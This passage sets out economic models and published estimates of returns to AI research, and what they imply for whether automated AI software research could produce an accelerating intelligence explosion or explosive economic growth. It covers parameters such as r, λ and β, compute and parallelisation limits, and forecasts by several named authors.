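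The data on growth cannot settle how much of the decline belongs to ideas and how much to their use. The blog post *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It’s Not Ideas* shows why by adding one more parameter, σ, for how strongly ideas raise output. If a 1% rise in the stock of ideas raises productivity by σ percent, then on a steady growth path:

growth rate of productivity = σ × λ × growth rate of S / β

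Halving σ has the same effect on growth as doubling β. Bloom and colleagues in effect set σ and λ to 1 and attribute the whole measured decline to β. If σ were 0.5, their estimate of 3.1 for the economy would correspond to a β of 1.55 for ideas. *against the burden of knowledge*, a later piece by the post's author, concedes that the argument proved only that "Something Is Getting Harder And We Aren't Sure What."

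A forecast about AI depends partly on whether ideas must pass through the market before they raise productivity. With σ at 0.5, AI researchers who doubled the stock of ideas would raise the economy's productivity by only 41%. If research is funded out of that output, the number of researchers also grows by less in the next round. This cancels the benefit of the lower β, so the whole economy's growth is no more likely to accelerate than the higher β implied. An AI developer that improves its own software can use each idea without waiting for customers or competitors. The lower β would then apply without this offsetting effect, and the figure of 3.1 for the US economy would overstate how fast returns diminish.

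## Estimates for AI research, and what they imply for growth

The values of β for chips, crops and the US economy are a poor guide to AI software, so several researchers have estimated r for AI directly, again dividing the growth rate of the technology by that of research effort. They usually measure the technology by its algorithmic efficiency, which rises when a system needs less computation to reach a fixed performance level. They usually measure research effort by counting either AI companies' staff or the people who publish papers in a field.

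Two figures that Tadepalli cites give a rough estimate of r. Between 2012 and 2023, the computation needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every 8.4 months, so efficiency doubled about 1.4 times a year. OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3-fold a year since late 2022, or about 1.2 doublings a year. Dividing 1.4 by 1.2 gives an r of about 1.2. The two periods barely overlap, but AI companies publish so little about their own research that such mismatches are hard to avoid.

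### Published estimates of r

Ege Erdil and co-authors estimated r for chess programs in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated it for computer vision and language models, counting the people who published papers in each field. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated r for AI software in general the same year.

| Source | Field | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
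| Erdil and co-authors | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI software in general | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the efficiency of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central values are a little above 1, the threshold for acceleration, but only one range lies entirely above it.

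Davidson and Houlden's figure is partly a judgement. According to Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), data on image recognition suggest an r of about 1.4. Davidson and Houlden adjusted this estimate upwards because better software also gives AI systems new abilities, and downwards for obstacles such as limited computation for experiments.

Tadepalli gives half the weight to a study of what it costs to run openly available language models. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, the study found that efficiency improved 3.2-fold a year, which by itself would give an r of 1.36. The other half goes to three studies of training efficiency, which bring the result down to 1.07.

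Much of the uncertainty comes from the rate of algorithmic progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates from 1.5-fold a year, for training small models, to 10-fold a year, for all software improvements together. If research staff grow 2.4-fold a year, the lower estimate gives an r of about 0.5 and the higher about 2.6.

### From r to a speed

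Chan and colleagues calculate how quickly progress would accelerate once AI systems did all of AI research. They average Ho and Whitfill's central estimates across three fields of AI, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^0.39, so it rises by a factor of 1.31 with each doubling of A, and each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before.

Growth becomes ten times faster after about 8.5 doublings, which Chan and colleagues round up to nine. They assume that the first takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements take to double training efficiency. The nine doublings therefore take:

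4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

This timetable depends on an unusually high λ. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers multiplies their output by 2.6, whereas most economists expect the multiple to be below 2 because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. With the same r but a λ of 1, the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months, and with a λ of 0.5 it takes about 44 months.

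An r just above 1 also has much milder consequences. With Tadepalli's 1.07 and a λ of 1, each doubling takes 96% as long as the one before. Progress becomes ten times faster only after 51 doublings, which take about seven and a half years and increase efficiency more than a quadrillion-fold. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that language models learn about 100,000 times less efficiently than people. Software may eventually surpass the brain by a wide margin, but its efficiency would very probably reach some limit before increasing a quadrillion-fold.

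Training time is another difficulty. In the 17-month calculation, the third doubling takes 2.6 months and the ninth about two weeks, but training a leading model can take three months or more. Developers could keep improving an existing model instead of training a new one, and more efficient methods would shorten training. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, expects faster-than-exponential progress to end around when developers can no longer shorten the time between generations.

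### More copies and more abilities

The standard equation treats research labour as a single quantity, so enough poor researchers can replace an excellent one. Tadepalli objects that this would make some number of first-year computer science students better at AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The alternative is to divide research into tasks and track both the share of tasks that AI can do and how much work a unit of computation does on those tasks.

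Tasks are complements in this model, so doing more of one cannot fully make up for a shortage of another. Under Tadepalli's central assumption about how well tasks substitute for each other, if AI can do half of the tasks and people must do the rest, even unlimited computing power would raise research output only about sixfold. If AI could do 90% of the tasks, the limit would be about 370 times the output of the human researchers alone. Efficiency gains therefore cannot sustain an acceleration unless AI also keeps taking over more tasks.

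Taking over more tasks isn't enough either to produce a software intelligence explosion, meaning a self-sustaining acceleration on fixed hardware. AI systems that can do more kinds of work have to spread the same computing power over all of it. Only better efficiency enlarges the total supply of AI labour, much as population growth enlarges the supply of human researchers. Progress in the range of tasks AI can do and progress in efficiency each have their own r, and both must exceed 1 for an explosion to occur.

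For efficiency, r is the 1.07 in the table. To estimate the other r, Tadepalli uses data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. METR measures how long a task can be, in the time a skilled person needs for it, before a model's success rate falls to 50%. Since 2023 this length has doubled about every 131 days, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to software. If long tasks are the same share of AI research as of METR's tests, each doubling lets AI do about 60% of the work that previously needed people. The resulting r is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

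That higher figure is less reliable. The distribution of long tasks is based on only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, the longest of which took 18.5 hours. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, which much research lacks. AI may therefore be taking over real research more slowly than the calculation implies.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, varying the uncertain inputs. Both values of r exceeded 1 in 49% of them. Only the r for efficiency fell short in 37%, only the r for the share of tasks in 7%, and both in the remaining 7%. The 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because Tadepalli chose the input ranges to span published estimates, which come from a period when people did most of the research. The model also leaves out the computation needed for experiments, and the central estimate for efficiency is so close to 1 that a small change in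 it would move many simulations across the threshold. The share of simulations with an explosion ranged from zero in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress to 85% in the fifth with the fastest.

Forethought also estimates about a 50% chance that software alone would produce accelerating progress. This judgement draws on much of the same evidence, so it adds little independent support.

All of these estimates concern research that AI does largely by itself. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain itself. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, and calculate that for the feedback to sustain itself, a one-point rise would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Using the gains that AI engineers report, they estimate that the actual increase has been about 9% since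 the launch of coding agents. They call this a back-of-the-envelope figure, and it has been rising.

### Experiments and parallel work

AI researchers test most of their ideas by running experiments, which need computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training of its models. If research input includes experiments as well as staff, and experiments get about two-thirds of the weight, it has grown about 3.2-fold a year instead of 2.4-fold, and Tadepalli's r for efficiency falls from 1.07 to 0.80.

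With fixed hardware, even the value of 0.80 applies only if better software reduces the compute each experiment needs as well as increasing the number of researchers. If experiments still need as much compute, only labour, which is a third of research input, can grow, and the effective value is below 0.3.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* is optimistic on this point because better algorithms have made experiments more efficient in the past. Chan and colleagues object that if researchers can learn what works in the largest models only by testing it at nearly that size, more efficient methods will lead to better models but also to correspondingly more demanding experiments. A given stock of chips would then support the same number of useful experiments as before.

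The evidence does not settle which is right. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure whether labour can replace computation in AI research. They found that it can replace computation easily when they counted all research computing, but not at all when they counted only experiments on the scale of the largest models. Researchers already use very small experiments to predict some results of larger ones. Better prediction might remove the need for large experiments, but nobody has shown that it would.

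The number of researchers who can usefully work at the same time may also be limited. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they have to design, build and test improvements in sequence. In the standard equation, by contrast, enough researchers can produce any rate of progress as long as λ is above zero.

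Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, therefore adds a ceiling on useful research effort. The ceiling rises as people or AI systems invent better ways to divide and combine work. If it rises as fast as the supply of AI researchers, the usual condition on r still holds. If it rises more slowly than that but faster than the technology, progress accelerates less. If it rises only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automation may make progress faster without making it accelerate.

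A historical r below 1 would still count against an explosion in Trammell's model, but an r above 1 is no longer enough to predict one. AI systems may start with an advantage, since new copies can share code and results without years of education. But the copies' similarity is a drawback, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than Einstein and Bohr. Researchers could measure the limit on useful copies by giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same research problem and seeing when extra agents stop helping.

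Both problems make it riskier to assume that past returns will persist, and so does the growth of computing power during the period the data cover. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older kinds of language model with and without later innovations. By their calculation, efficiency rose 6,930-fold between 2012 and 2023, but all except a factor of 2.6 came from changes that work much better at larger scale. If progress on fixed hardware were limited to that remainder, r would be about 0.1. This is probably too pessimistic, because a developer that stopped buying chips would still have a very large stock of them and could look for methods that work well at that scale. But the finding is a reason to expect a lower r on fixed hardware than the one estimated from historical data.

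Some errors bias the estimates in the opposite direction. Chan and colleagues point out that most estimates ignore improvements made after a model's initial training, and that a more intelligent AI researcher may be worth more than any number of less intelligent ones.

### Faster growth without r above 1

For the US economy, r is only about 0.32, so automated research alone would not accelerate economic growth. But a much faster-growing research workforce could still speed it up greatly, as William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They estimate that each year AI systems become about ten times cheaper to run and the computing power available to run them grows 2.5-fold, so the supply of AI labour grows 25-fold. The human research workforce grows by about 4% a year. Once AI contributes as much research as people do, total research effort will grow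 at close to the AI rate.

MacAskill and Moorhouse set λ to 0.75 and β to 2.4, so research effort that grows by 4% a year raises productivity by 1.25% a year. Research effort has to rise about 600-fold to fit a century of progress at that rate into a decade. An initial increase of roughly 21-fold makes progress ten times faster, and growth of 40% a year then maintains that pace as ideas become harder to find.

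Their conservative scenario goes well beyond this. Even if training runs stop getting larger and software progress does not feed on itself, AI research effort grows fivefold a year for ten years after it matches human effort. Productivity rises about 50-fold, equivalent to more than 300 years of progress at the current rate.

The argument's weak point is the ten-million-fold increase in research effort. The US data used to estimate β cover a 23-fold increase over eight decades, and assuming a constant λ rules out the kind of ceiling Trammell describes. MacAskill and Moorhouse test this in a footnote, using an equation in which extra researchers help less and less. Productivity growth then reaches about 20% a year, but only because the equation also omits the rising difficulty of finding ideas. They concede that the case for a century of progress in a decade "no longer seems clear" once that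 difficulty is included.

They also acknowledge that many fields depend on physical experiments and equipment. They reply that rapid progress in areas such as mathematics and computer science could raise the average even if medicine did not advance, and that abundant AI labour would design much better experiments. This argument is more convincing for knowledge than for income, because GDP growth depends on what people produce and buy.

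### Feedback through other industries and investment

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. Better software can help engineers design chips, for instance, and better chips can run more AI researchers. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh diminishing returns, so no sector has to pass the threshold by itself.

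A high β for the economy can be compatible with accelerating growth because several feedback loops can act together. In a simplified model that Cunningham and colleagues derive for AI, the strengths of the loops add up. If software improvement contributed 0.7 and investment paid for by AI's output contributed 0.4, the total would be 1.1, above the 1 needed for acceleration. Forethought also adds the r of chip technology, which it puts at about 4, to that of software. It considers acceleration about 75% likely with both, and about 90% likely if AI and robots can also build the chip factories. However, loops that depend on new factories would be slower, because factories take far longer to build than software takes to install.

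Davidson and colleagues also run a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. In the simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and output becomes infinite within six years. As with the simpler equation, infinite output stands for a period of very fast growth. The six years begin only after software research is fully automated, and the result assumes that the trends continue. Davidson and colleagues find that tasks that remain hard to automate do not prevent the explosion if automation spreads fast enough.

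In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) doubt that it will spread that fast. They accept that growth theory allows an explosion and that AI's abilities are already growing explosively. But they consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline, compared with about 2% now. At 4.7%, income doubles in 15 years. At 16.6%, it rises tenfold in 15 years and a hundredfold in 30.

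In their view, double-digit growth requires several things to happen together. Automation has to spread quickly through the whole economy, AI has to accelerate research, and firms have to invest and find buyers for the extra output. AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy much of the value, and people have to keep spending heavily on whatever AI produces. If an industry accounts for 5% of spending and doubles its output in a year, it adds about five percentage points to that year's GDP growth. But if its prices then collapse and people spend the savings on things that still need human workers, each further doubling adds less.

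Cunningham and colleagues give another reason AI progress and economic growth could diverge. AI systems may become very good at improving algorithms, where they can quickly check their results, without improving as much at other work. Algorithmic progress could then accelerate with little benefit to the rest of the economy.

The six-year simulation directly conflicts with the 4–5% baseline only if software research is fully automated by about 2035, early enough for the six years to fall within Moll and Imas's period. They have bet that US growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. Winning would do little to support their lower baseline, since they would also win if growth reached 12%.
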